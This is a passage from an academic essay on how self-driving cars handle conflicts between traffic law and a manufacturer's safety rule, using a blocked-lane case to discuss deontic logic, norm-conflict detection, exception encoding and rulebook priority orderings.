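The chess comparison makes it plausible that a machine could reach good ethical decisions, but it does not show that a machine can have obligations. A chess program can find the best move without being answerable for losing, and a car might find the best trajectory without being answerable for a bad one. Wandmacher (2016) goes further in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. Charisi and colleagues prefer to treat moral agency as a sliding scale. They also warn that philosophers developed existing moral theories for human decision-makers,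 so it is unclear how well those theories apply to machines.

### The designers' dilemma or the car's

If the car has no obligations of its own, the people who built it are the obvious candidates to bear them. Charisi and colleagues observe that a person can have their own motive to behave ethically, whereas a machine's motive comes from its designers, its users and regulators. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair note that human reactions in an accident are mostly fast and emotional. Developers, however, have time to think about a car's response and determine it in advance. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids likewise start from the premise that some collisions are unavoidable, so someone has to program a response to them.

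A blocked lane is much easier to foresee than most collisions. The Stanford thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* reports experiments with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The experiments show the effects of different design choices. Designers make the important decisions in such a test before the car sets off.

Deciding in advance also means setting a policy for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver deals with one lorry. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 such lorries a year. If the cars always wait, they stand in open lanes for a total of 50 hours. If they always cross, they spend about 67 minutes over solid lines. At that scale, a risk that seems negligible on one occasion may well lead to an injury. The developer's decision is also more deliberate than a human driver's. New Atlas's report on the Stanford research raises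 the question of whether it is right to program a car ahead of time to break the law.

An obvious objection to calling this the designers' dilemma is that the designers may never have thought of the situation. They wrote two general rules, and the lorry, the solid line and the missing shoulder came together later. Charisi and colleagues hold that an algorithm for ethical decisions has to specify every scenario in which such a decision can arise, but nobody can do that for public roads. When an unforeseen conflict occurs, the car applies the rules to the facts, so it seems natural to say that the car faces the dilemma.

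The conflict comes to light in the car, but it does not follow that the car has the obligations. Suppose a man sets up automatic payments for his rent and his child's maintenance, then loses his job. On the first of the month, his account covers only one of them, and the bank's computer pays the rent while he is asleep. The computer detected the conflict and settled it, but he still owes the maintenance. In the same way, a car can be the first to detect a conflict between obligations that belong to its manufacturer.

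The comparison would be less convincing if cars were more like employees. An employee given two incompatible orders can face a dilemma of their own, even if their employer was also at fault. In 2007, Moor described explicit ethical agents as futuristic. That description is now dated because language models can give reasons for crossing the line or for waiting, but giving reasons doesn't make them accountable for the result.

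For present cars, the dilemma is better described as the manufacturer's. This makes it harder to show that every option was wrong, because a manufacturer has options that a car in a blocked lane lacks, such as keeping its cars off narrow roads or rewriting the standing rule. Once the car is behind the lorry, it is too late for either, and the conflict may then be self-imposed, because the manufacturer's earlier choices led to it.

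### What moral residue could mean for a car

There is no reason to think that a present-day car feels guilt, so its moral residue can only be practical. Moor suggests that people could hold a robot causally responsible for what it did and repair it if it malfunctioned. Repairing the car may prevent another accident, but only the company can make amends to someone already hurt.

The car's part is to keep a record. Charisi and colleagues argue that since a machine's ethical motives come from other people, its workings must be transparent to those people. For that, a log entry would need to show more than that the car stood still for 180 seconds. It could record that the car broke the standing rule to obey the solid-line rule, and what information the car had about traffic behind it. The company could then see that the standing rule still applied and report the breach to a regulator. But such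 a record is not evidence of a genuine dilemma, since engineers would want the same entry when one rule had clearly outweighed the other.

### Wright's argument for revising the rules

Ava Thomas Wright's *Rightful Machines* (2022) avoids most of these questions about agency by using Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may rightfully enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Duties of right concern only outward behaviour, so someone who honours a contract purely for fear of a lawsuit has still fully met their legal obligation. A machine with no motives of its own can meet such duties too, and Wright calls one that does so a rightful machine.

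On this view, two strict legal duties that contradict each other are a fault in the law. The argument has four steps:

1. People are moral equals, so nobody has a natural right to settle disputes about rights on everyone else's behalf.
2. Reason alone cannot settle all these disputes, so people need a public authority whose laws everyone could consent to.
3. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of two contradictory duties, because that would mean consenting to arbitrary coercion.
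4. Neither duty is therefore rightfully enforceable until the authority removes the contradiction.

The test of consent in the second and third steps comes from Kant. Wright's 2018 thesis, also called *Rightful Machines*, gives Kant's example of a law that reserves ruling rank for a hereditary class. The law is unjust because a whole people could not possibly agree to it.

Kant wrote that "a collision of duties and obligations is not even conceivable". Wright reads this as a demand on the people who make and apply the law, because it is false as a description of real legal systems. In Wright's traffic example, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base.

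Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* describes how a court might resolve a conflict between statutes. In its example, one statute requires punishing anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. The court could exempt minors from the first statute, exempt intentional killings from the second, or declare which statute takes priority. Each solution makes the law consistent without accepting that the court must break one of the statutes.

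Different authorities may choose different solutions. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier statement of the argument, describes a case in which five people illegally cross a highway in front of a self-driving car that can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist. If manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, one death costs less to compensate than five, so the manufacturer programs the car to swerve. If the pedestrians' own fault bars any claim, the manufacturer programs the car to go straight. The two liability rules lead to opposite outcomes, but each is rightfully enforceable where it applies.

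Some legal logicians hold a similar view about consistency. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins reject the option of declaring that whatever a person does is illegal, but they assume that the person's obligations are consistent, which is the point in dispute. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) takes the opposite view. It is contradictory to call the same animal a dog and a cat, but it is not illogical for two obligations to clash when a building is on fire and a sandstorm is blowing outside, because the people concerned will have to violate one of them and a violation is not a contradiction. This seems right as an account of what happens, and Wright could accept most of it, because the demand for consistency concerns what an authority may enforce.

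### Revising the rules in the lorry case

How Wright's argument applies to the lorry depends on the legal status of the standing rule. Wright holds that public law takes priority over private ethical judgement, and uses two trolley cases to explain when this settles a conflict. In the first, a bystander could save five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The bystander must not push him, because the law protects the man's life and the duty to save the five is only ethical. In the second, Foot's original case of the runaway tram, the driver has legal duties to the people on both tracks, so the priority of law cannot settle the conflict.

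If the standing rule is only the company's private opinion about safety, the lorry case resembles the footbridge case. The legislator has decided about solid lines, so the car waits. Waiting may be wrong just after a blind bend in fog. But drivers also have a legal duty of reasonable care, and the standing rule may be the company's attempt to specify what that duty requires. Two legal duties would then conflict, and a legislature or court would have to decide what duties drivers have to each other when a lane is blocked. The exceptions in German and British traffic rules roughly settle this. Another country might require vehicles to wait with their hazard lights on, and Wright's argument would allow that too.

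The manufacturer could remove the inconsistency faster by adding "unless leaving the lane would break traffic law" to its own rule. The car's instructions would then be consistent, but a driver approaching from behind would be in just as much danger. Wright's demand does not address this danger because it covers only enforceable legal duties. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* states that the demand would not apply to conflicts between purely ethical obligations. A moral dilemma could therefore persist even after the law was made consistent.

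The best reply to Wright is that the car must act before anyone can revise either duty. It has about 180 seconds, while a legislature may take years and a court rules only after somebody has brought a case. If Wright is right that neither duty is rightfully enforceable in the meantime, officials should not punish the manufacturer, but that does not settle whether the car should cross.

Wright offers a thin answer for the interim. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* says that if no law controls the case, one may, strictly legally speaking, resolve the conflict "however one wishes". The 2022 article suggests minimising violations of rights as an ethical fallback. In the lorry case, this would presumably mean comparing the collision risks of waiting and crossing. That is sensible, but it is a private judgement about which rule to set aside while both are in force. Wright's proposed program has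 the same limitation, because it requires a "ruling" that selects exactly one consistent set of obligations, and a car has no public authority to supply that ruling itself.

D'Amato and colleagues give a firmer answer. They say a developer who thinks a road rule restricts mobility without improving safety should raise it with regulators, and the car should obey the rule until it changes, unless a collision is imminent. On an empty road, the car would therefore wait in its lane behind the lorry, but decisions about the law would stay with public authorities.

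The delay matters less for a fleet than for human drivers. A court's decision about solid lines reaches most human drivers slowly, if at all, but a manufacturer can send a revised rule to all its cars at once. If the first car's log reaches people with the authority to change the rules, later cars may never face the same conflict. Wright's argument is therefore much more useful for deciding what should happen after the first car meets the lorry than for deciding what that car should do.

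## Telling a dilemma from an ordinary rule conflict in software

Software in the car has to detect when two obligations conflict, whoever bears them. This is difficult because the best-known logic of obligation becomes inconsistent when obligations conflict, and a simple search for clashing rules flags many conflicts that an exception already resolves.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

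Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means "it ought to be the case that p". The textbook version is *standard deontic logic*. In it, p is forbidden if O(¬p) holds, where ¬ means "not", and permitted if it is not forbidden. The logic has two axioms of its own:

$$\text{K:}\quad O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (O(p) \rightarrow O(q))$$

$$\text{D:}\quad \neg\,(O(p) \land O(\neg p))$$

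Under axiom K, if it ought to be the case that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. Under axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Another rule is that every logical truth ought to be the case, which sounds odd but causes no problems by itself.

In the lorry case, let *c* stand for "the car crosses the solid line" and *s* for "the car stands in the lane". Traffic law gives O(¬c) and the manufacturer gives O(¬s). They conflict because the lorry makes crossing the only way to avoid standing. The logic has no other way to register that the car cannot change this fact, so it goes in under the operator O as well:

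1. O(¬c), from traffic law.
2. O(¬s), from the manufacturer.
3. O(¬s → c), because the lorry leaves no other way out.
4. O(c), from 2 and 3 by axiom K.
5. ¬(O(c) ∧ O(¬c)), from axiom D.

Lines 1 and 4 together contradict line 5. Many defenders of moral dilemmas would reject line 4, but they cannot do so within standard deontic logic, because line 4 follows by axiom K.

A classical reasoner can derive any statement at all from a contradiction. Deleting axiom D does not solve the problem. Let *h* stand for "the car sounds its horn until the battery is flat". If the car ought to cross, then it ought to cross or sound its horn, because crossing makes "cross or sound the horn" true. (The same inference leads from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it", a well-known oddity of the logic.) But the car also ought not to cross. If it ought to do one of two things and ought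 not to do the first, it ought to do the second. The car therefore ought to sound its horn until the battery is flat. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this principle deontic explosion:

$$(O(A) \land O(\neg A)) \rightarrow O(B)$$

B can be anything, including not sounding the horn. A program that used this logic to find the obligatory manoeuvres would therefore list every manoeuvre. A trajectory planner that treats both rules as hard constraints fails in the opposite way, because it rejects both crossing and waiting, which leaves no options. Neither result shows which two rules conflict.

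*Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (Kulicki and Trypuz, 2019) proposes a repair called the Deontic Machine, designed with self-driving cars in mind. It combines Ross's prima facie duties with a many-valued logic, which has more values than true and false. An act that one norm requires and another forbids can have a separate value, so the conflict affects only that act and not the horn.

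The extra value can be interpreted in different ways. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) describes three systems that Kulicki and Trypuz published in 2016. A pessimistic system treats every conflicting option as forbidden, an optimistic one treats it as obligatory, and a neutral one treats it as neither. Crossing and waiting are both conflicting options, so each system classifies them the same way. The pessimistic system comes closest to what philosophers call a prohibition dilemma. All three keep the reasoning coherent, but none gives the car a reason to prefer one manoeuvre over the other.

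### Which obligations survive

A special value for conflicts does not show whether an exception has already cancelled one of the obligations. Liao and colleagues designed their Jiminy Advisor to address this problem. They write each norm as an if–then rule, and the software derives an obligation from it only when the "if" part holds. Their norms come in three kinds. *Regulative* norms create obligations, *permissive* norms create exceptions, and *constitutive* norms define what something counts as, for example that a signature on the right document counts as a contract.

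The software builds an argument for each conclusion from these norms, and arguments with incompatible conclusions can defeat each other. Facts defeat everything they contradict. Permissions defeat obligations, because an exception is pointless if the general rule still overrides it. Two incompatible obligations are equally strong by default, so each defeats the other. An *extension* is a set of arguments that don't defeat each other and that together defeat any argument that defeats one of them. A dilemma exists if an obligation in one extension is incompatible with an obligation in another.

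The lorry case needs only a few norms, with L for traffic law and M for the manufacturer.

| Norm | Kind | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Regulative | A solid line borders the lane | The car must keep off the line |
| M1 | Regulative | The lane is open to moving traffic | The car must not stand in it |
| L2 (exception variant only) | Permissive | A stationary vehicle blocks the lane | The car may cross the line |

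In the bare variant, the software derives one obligation from L1 and one from M1. They defeat each other, which gives two extensions, one requiring the car to keep off the line and the other requiring it not to stand in the lane. This is a dilemma by Jiminy's definition. In the exception variant, the permission from L2 defeats the obligation from L1. This leaves one extension, in which the car may cross the line and must not stand in the lane. L1 and M1 still conflict, so a program that only compared norms would wrongly report a dilemma.

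Jiminy needs a list of which conclusions are incompatible, and Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied it. A fixed list works for a smart speaker, because collecting data without permission is incompatible with protecting privacy in any house. But as the shoulder variant shows, a car's obligations to keep off the line and not to stand in the lane are incompatible only when there is no shoulder. The car's planner would therefore have to check whether any trajectory satisfies both obligations before Jiminy could apply its logic.

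Two modelling choices can also hide a real dilemma, and one is how cautious the software is. In their smart speaker example, Liao and colleagues look for extensions that are as large as possible. The stricter grounded setting accepts only arguments that can be defended without choosing between conflicting ones. When the software pools the arguments from L1 and M1, neither qualifies, so the only extension contains no obligations and the software finds no dilemma. Liao and colleagues warn that this setting easily produces empty recommendations. Defeasible deontic logic, which researchers in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) used to encode traffic rules, is similarly sceptical and avoids contradictory conclusions. An engineer using either method would need a separate check for obligations that have cancelled each other out.

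The other choice is how to handle time. Jiminy lets facts defeat obligations because an obligation that the car has already broken cannot guide its next action. If the engineers enter "the car is standing in the lane" as a fact, it defeats the obligation from M1 as soon as the car stops. Only the solid-line rule is left, so the car waits behind the lorry and the system records no conflict. To avoid this, M1 has to apply to the next few seconds, so that the obligation is renewed for as long as the car stands there. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) starts from a richer logic that represents time and what an agent can do, and applies it to part of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

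Even a well-built detector shows only that the encoded norms leave the matter open, which falls short of a genuine moral dilemma.

### Obstacle or traffic

Several extensions can also appear because the parties disagree about what the situation is. Liao and colleagues call this a "normative conflict", though *classification conflict* is a clearer name. In their example, a smart speaker overhears a conversation that one party considers blasphemy and another does not. This may or may not lead them to disagree about what the device should do.

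Suppose L2 applies only when an "obstacle" blocks the lane. Under traffic law, a vehicle with a driver in the cab counts as traffic, but under the manufacturer's definitions, any vehicle that has stood still for 30 seconds with its hazard lights on is an obstacle. The lorry's hazard lights have been flashing for a minute, and its driver is in the cab, phoning for help. If the two definitions have equal standing, Jiminy's method gives three extensions.

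| The lorry counts as | The car must | May it cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Keep off the line | No |
| Traffic | Not stand in the lane | No |
| An obstacle | Not stand in the lane | Yes |

The dilemma here depends entirely on whether the lorry is classified as an obstacle. If everyone agreed that it was, only the last row would remain. The two parties lack an agreed definition of "obstacle", and better sensors would not help, since both already know that the driver is in the cab. An engineer who saw only the clash between L1 and M1 might rank the two rules instead of defining the term, and that ranking would then be wrong on every other road.

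Such disagreements can arise unnoticed when rules are translated into code. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate German rules about solid white lines into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. One rule prohibits using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid line. The Prolog version applies only if both the driver and the other vehicle are "driving on" the same lane. Read literally, it doesn't cover overtaking a broken-down lorry, because the lorry isn't driving. A car relying on this version would therefore cross the line without detecting any conflict.

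### Four levels of conflict

When several parties are involved, whether the software finds a dilemma also depends on how much it combines before looking for one. Liao and colleagues distinguish four levels, and a dilemma may disappear at any of them. The last column gives a change to the lorry case that would remove the dilemma at each level.

| Level | What the software combines | What would remove the dilemma |
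|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it evaluates each party's norms separately and compares the results | Traffic law contains the exception L2 |
| 2 | The parties' finished arguments | Traffic law expressly permits standing behind a broken-down vehicle, which cancels M1 |
| 3 | The norms themselves, so one argument can draw on several parties | Traffic law permits crossing to pass an "obstacle", and only the manufacturer defines that word |
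| 4 | The above, plus norms about whose norms prevail | A norm puts traffic law above the manufacturer here |

The third level is the most interesting because neither party could reach the conclusion alone. The manufacturer could also abuse it by defining "obstacle" broadly, which would in effect let the company decide when its own cars may use a legal exception.

Permissions raise a similar worry. Liao and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's observation that once a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it, which justifies the entry for level 2. But their formal definition lets a permission defeat an obligation regardless of who issued each one. A manufacturer could therefore add the norm "the car may cross a solid line when the road is clear", and the software would treat the legal prohibition as cancelled. A car using this scheme would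 need a restriction on whose norms each party may create exceptions to.

Combining more norms does not always reduce the number of dilemmas. In the smart speaker example, Liao and colleagues find three at level 1, two at level 2 and five at level 3. The number rises at level 3 because of an argument that neither party could make alone, in which the manufacturer's norms establish that it does business in Norway and the legal norms then require it to comply with data protection law. When Liao and colleagues replace that legal requirement with an exception, a permission not to protect users' privacy, all the dilemmas at level 3 disappear. The fourth level, which ranks the parties, is for cases where no such exception exists.

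### Why exceptions are hard to encode

Real traffic codes contain many exceptions. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) examines the Dutch rules, which mostly state an obligation and then add exceptions as explicit permissions. For example, drivers must keep to the right as much as possible, but cyclists may ride in pairs. Prakken thinks logicians have essentially solved the problem of representing rules with exceptions like these, and describes two ways to do it.

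Software can handle conflicting traffic rules in two ways. One is to keep the rules separate and record which takes priority. For example, a Dutch driver must keep to the rightmost lane, need not do so in a motorway traffic jam, and must obey a police officer's instructions. The officer's instructions override both other rules, and the traffic jam rule overrides the general one. The other way is to write these priorities into the rules themselves. The general rule then reads "keep to the rightmost lane unless an exception applies", followed by a list of exceptions that includes traffic jams and officers' instructions. The traffic jam rule gets its own exception for officers' instructions.

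The compiled version is longer, but each rule lists everything that could override it. This lets an engineer link a manoeuvre to a single rule and its exceptions, without tracing priorities through the whole code. For the lorry case, a compiled rule might forbid crossing a solid line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, or a police officer directs the car across.

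This works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of and can state precisely. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and Prakken treats it as an unstated exception to all the more specific rules. Behind the lorry, waiting impedes traffic and crossing might endanger it. To apply the exception, the software would have to judge how dangerous each option is, which is most of the original problem. Prakken concludes that rule-based techniques cannot handle clauses like this, nor can they recognise the need for an exception that nobody has programmed. He doesn't expect much help from court decisions either, because there are too few useful ones and they vary too much. He suggests that government, industry and perhaps insurers agree on working definitions of vague terms. For the lorry, they might agree that a lane is blocked once a vehicle has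 stood in it for a minute with its hazard lights on. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be the same for every manufacturer.

Engineers can also be tempted to encode exceptions that the law does not contain. Prakken gives examples of behaviour that is illegal but socially acceptable, such as changing lanes to pass a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden but nothing is coming. If engineers entered this as a legal exception, the car's log would record an unlawful lane change as lawful, and the company would have no reason to ask regulators to change the rule.

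Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023), keep the two apart. In their terms, an exception is a case where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, while a violation is a case where the driver simply breaks it. They write rules in a temporal logic, which can express what must hold at every moment of a drive. In the same style, the solid-line rule with its exception would be:

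$$G\big(\textit{solid line} \rightarrow (\neg\,\textit{cross} \lor (\textit{lane blocked} \land \textit{oncoming lane clear}))\big)$$

G means "at every moment". A monitor can test a trajectory against this formula and will accept a crossing only if the exception applies. In Manas and Paschke's own example, a car at a red light must stop before the line unless a priority vehicle such as an ambulance is behind it, in which case it may cross. Their formula joins the two possibilities with "or", so it permits the car to cross but does not require it to make way. A car that stays at the line and blocks the ambulance also satisfies the formula.

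A human understands "do not cross the solid line" at once, but as Manas and Paschke point out, a machine needs an exact definition of crossing, which might mean a wheel touching the paint or the whole car passing over it. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes one way to set such thresholds, in which researchers analysed hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to find how far sideways a car typically moves before it interferes with others. This makes a vague rule measurable, but it also makes common practice the standard, even if that practice is careless.

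Language models could take over some of this work. Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road sign, the solid white line. Even a short traffic rule can therefore need a lot of interpretation. Their best method has the model identify who must do what and describe the road scene in words before writing the Prolog. It got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 and 11 for two simpler methods. The exact scores matter little, because the lead is only three rules and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. Even with a better model, wrong translations would be hard to spot, because a rule with a missing exception still runs. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead proposes that the car look up the law for each situation, but warns that language models easily hallucinate when they have to retrieve the applicable provisions from a large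 body of law.

Engineers could find some missing exceptions before a car encounters them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling traffic rules as small machines with clocks, running them side by side, and having a program search their combined states for conflicts. For the lorry case, the search would also need a model of the road and what can block it. Manas and colleagues caution that the number of states to search grows very quickly, so rare combinations are the most likely to be missed.

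### Conflicts the car only believes in

All these methods rely on the car having correct information about the road. If that information is wrong, the car may detect a dilemma that does not exist. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes actual conflicts from believed ones. When a conflict is only believed, some option would satisfy everyone, but the car has not found it.

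The formal model behind this distinction comes from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). In its example, car A is heading for an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane highway while car B approaches from behind in the other lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its laser scanner indicates that B is slow. A's goal is to change lanes after B has passed if B is fast, and before B arrives if B is slow. A treats both speeds as possible and looks for a single plan that works for both. No such plan exists, so A believes that it may be in conflict with B.

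Damm and colleagues then have the cars exchange information, starting with what they can observe. If B reports that it is fast and A trusts the report, A can rule out the other possibility and wait for B to pass. If B might still brake, A requests its plans. If B does not share them, A can request that B adopt A's goals. The cars negotiate over which goals to give up only if all this fails. The order makes sense because each step requires more cooperation and leaves the cars less privacy.

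The same reasoning applies to the lorry. Suppose wet leaves cover a strip beside the lane that could be a paved shoulder or a ditch, and the car's map doesn't show which. Pulling over would satisfy both rules if the strip is paved but would be a serious mistake if it is a ditch. No plan satisfies both rules in both cases, so the car detects a dilemma. If the strip is paved, this is really the shoulder variant, and creeping forward two metres for a better view might be enough to show it. However, the car is standing in the lane while it looks. Doing so for a few seconds is probably worthwhile to avoid breaking either rule for longer, but a car just after a blind bend may not have that much time.

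Damm and colleagues model conflicts between two road users, whereas the lorry case concerns two sets of rules for one car. Rakow and colleagues handle the single-car case by treating the car's moral and social obligations as the goals of a second, imaginary agent. Unlike another driver, this agent cannot get in the car's way, so the car can always ignore it. They admit it is unclear how often a car may ignore the agent before it counts as misaligned. Their work is a design proposal, and Damm and colleagues tried their method only on a small case study, so neither group has shown that its approach would work reliably in traffic.

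Rakow and colleagues list three ways to remove a conflict at the design stage. Engineers can improve the car's beliefs (for instance, by adding a sensor), change what it can do, or relax its goals. Only the first suits a conflict that arises solely from mistaken beliefs. If the car keeps mistaking shoulders for ditches, relaxing the standing rule would not correct that error and would make the car less careful.

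A car can also be in a conflict without detecting it. In Rakow and colleagues' example, a car programmed to save time and avoid upsetting cyclists overtakes them closely, and cannot detect that they are frightened. In the lorry example, the solid line might be so worn that the car classifies it as dashed and crosses it, apparently in line with both rules. This mistake is harder to correct than a false alarm because the car runs no check and logs nothing unusual. Rakow and colleagues suggest letting people report behaviour that troubled them and comparing the reports with the car's records. Engineers could trace an oncoming driver's complaint to the worn line only if the car had kept its images of it.

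## How a priority ordering settles a conflict

Once the software has detected a conflict, it has to pick a trajectory. In the ordering variant of the lorry case, the developers have stated in advance which rule prevails, so the car breaks the other one. The ordering doesn't specify how to measure a breach or how much a tiny or unlikely breach should count, and those choices can change the manoeuvre even when the ordering stays the same.

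### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. In their terms, a rule is a function *r* that gives every possible trajectory *x* a number, *r(x)*. The number is zero if the trajectory fully complies and grows with the severity of the breach. In a rulebook made up of such rules, trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more, there is a higher-ranking rule that *y* breaks more:

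$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Here *r′ > r* means that *r′* ranks above *r*. If *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*, then *x* is strictly better.

In the lorry case, violations of the solid-line rule can be measured by the seconds the car spends over the line, and violations of the standing rule by the seconds it stands in the lane. Suppose the manufacturer's standing rule ranks above the legal solid-line rule. Crossing breaks only the solid-line rule, for 4 seconds, and waiting breaks only the standing rule, for 180 seconds. Crossing is at least as good as waiting because waiting breaks the higher-ranking rule more. Waiting is not at least as good as crossing, because no rule ranks above the standing rule to make up for the 180 seconds. The car therefore crosses.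 If the solid-line rule ranks first, the same reasoning favours waiting.

When the ordering is total, the planner compares trajectories the way a dictionary orders words. It checks the top rule first and moves to the next only if the trajectories tie. A rule against collisions could rank above the other two without affecting the lorry case, since neither option is expected to cause a collision. If a van then came up behind too fast to stop, waiting would break the collision rule, so the car would cross, even with the law ranked above the standing rule.

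A rulebook contains no hard constraints. A planner that treats both rules as hard constraints rejects both options and has nothing left to choose. Censi and colleagues avoid this by letting the car break any rule and giving it a worse score when it does, so the planner can still pick the least bad outcome when all of them are terrible.

This makes it important to grade breaches by severity. Censi and colleagues give the example of a rule that scores a car 0 if it obeys a 45 km/h speed limit and 1 if it doesn't. Once the car has to exceed the limit, the rule gives it no reason to slow down again. They recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. Likewise, if the solid-line rule were scored only 0 or 1, a car that had passed the lorry would have no reason to return promptly to its lane.

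Their overtaking test closely resembles the lorry case. A stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The top rule is not to get stuck behind it, and the bottom rule favours short paths. Between them, in either order, are a rule to stay in the lane and a rule to keep some sideways clearance from obstacles.

| Trajectory | Rules it breaks, apart from path length | Place with lane keeping above clearance | Place with clearance above lane keeping |
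|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | Blockage, clearance | 4th | 4th |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | Clearance | 1st | 3rd |
| Pass over the lane boundary | Lane keeping | 2nd | 1st |
| Pass over the boundary on a longer path | Lane keeping | 3rd | 2nd |

When Censi and colleagues ran the two rulebooks on the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe, the car squeezed past with the first and crossed the boundary with the second. The broken-down lorry fills its lane, so the car can't squeeze past it. Under either rulebook the car would cross the line, because the rule against getting stuck outranks lane keeping. A developer who wanted the car to stay behind a solid line would have to rank the rule against crossing one above the rule against getting stuck.

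### Choosing between two collisions

An ordering can also decide whom the car hits. In another nuTonomy experiment, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when, as far as its planner could tell, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. One was in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane, and both were approaching at 1.0 m/s. Censi and colleagues limited braking to 3.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of

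$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{9.5^2}{2 \times 3.5} \approx 12.9 \text{ m}$$

The car could not have stopped in time even if both vehicles had been parked. Both were approaching, and if the car had braked at once and stayed in its lane, it would have hit the one in front after about 1.5 seconds, while still moving at roughly 4 m/s.

The experiment measured the severity of a collision by the car's own speed at impact. In the first rulebook, a single rule covered all collisions. The planner steered the car into the vehicle in the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more room to brake, which lowered its speed at impact.

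The second rulebook had one rule for collisions that are the car's fault and a lower-ranking rule for collisions that someone else causes. The vehicle in the car's lane was driving against the traffic, so a crash with it would be the other driver's fault. If the car swerved, it would hit a vehicle that was where it should be, and the crash would be the car's fault. The planner therefore kept the car in its lane, even though this meant a faster impact.

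By the experiment's own measure, the second ordering accepts more harm to avoid liability. A reasonable defence is that the people in the opposite lane have done nothing wrong and are entitled to expect that other cars will not swerve into them. But fairness to them and the manufacturer's interest in avoiding lawsuits favour the same manoeuvre here, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid the child only by scraping a parked vehicle. Suppose also that the law would blame the child for being hit but would blame the car for the scrape. With only these two rules, the car would hit the child. Censi and colleagues also describe a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, and they put human safety at the top of their full hierarchy. Ranked above liability, such a rule would make the car scrape the parked vehicle.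 The car's choice therefore depends on which rules rank above liability. Censi and colleagues think national regulations, developed after public debate, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that engineers should not.

Many people would probably prefer that the car avoid being at fault unless this makes the collision much worse. No ranking of the two collision rules can express this compromise, because the higher rule prevails however large the difference in harm.

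### Strict ranking and weighted sums

Weights can express such a compromise, because the planner adds up the penalties for all the breaches. In the lorry case, let *w*ₗ be the weight of the law and *w*ₛ the weight of the safety rule, each per second of breach. The car crosses if

$$4\,w_l < 180\,w_s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{w_l}{w_s} < 45$$

The car would therefore still cross even if the law had 44 times the safety rule's weight per second. If the lorry were going to move off after 20 seconds, the car would cross only if the law's weight were less than 5 times the safety rule's. This sensitivity to the length of the wait is an advantage over strict ranking, which treats 20 seconds and three hours alike.

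The weakness of weights is that they depend on units. With equal weights, crossing has a penalty of 4 and waiting has a penalty of 180, so the car crosses. If another engineer records standing time in minutes without changing the weights, the penalty for waiting falls to 3 and the car waits, even though nothing on the road has changed. Multiplying the standing rule's weight by 60 would correct the mistake, but someone has to notice it first, and a real planner adds up breaches in metres, seconds and metres per second. A strict ranking is immune to this error because 180 seconds and 3 minutes are both more than zero.

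Strict ranking has the opposite fault, because it lets a trivial breach of the higher rule outweigh a grave breach of the lower one. If the law ranks first, the car will wait behind the lorry for an hour rather than let one tyre touch the line for a tenth of a second. If the safety rule ranks first, the car will drive on the wrong side of the line for a minute rather than stand still for one second. Ross would have objected to both, since he thought a usually weaker duty could prevail when enough was at stake.

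A related problem is that lower rules may hardly ever matter. Suppose the standing rule ranks first and the car can get round the lorry in two ways. It can stand for 0.5 seconds and then spend 4 seconds over the line, or stand for 0.4 seconds and then spend 10 seconds over the line. The planner picks the second because the car stands for less time. The line rule would affect the choice only if the breaches of the standing rule tied, and finely measured breaches almost never do.

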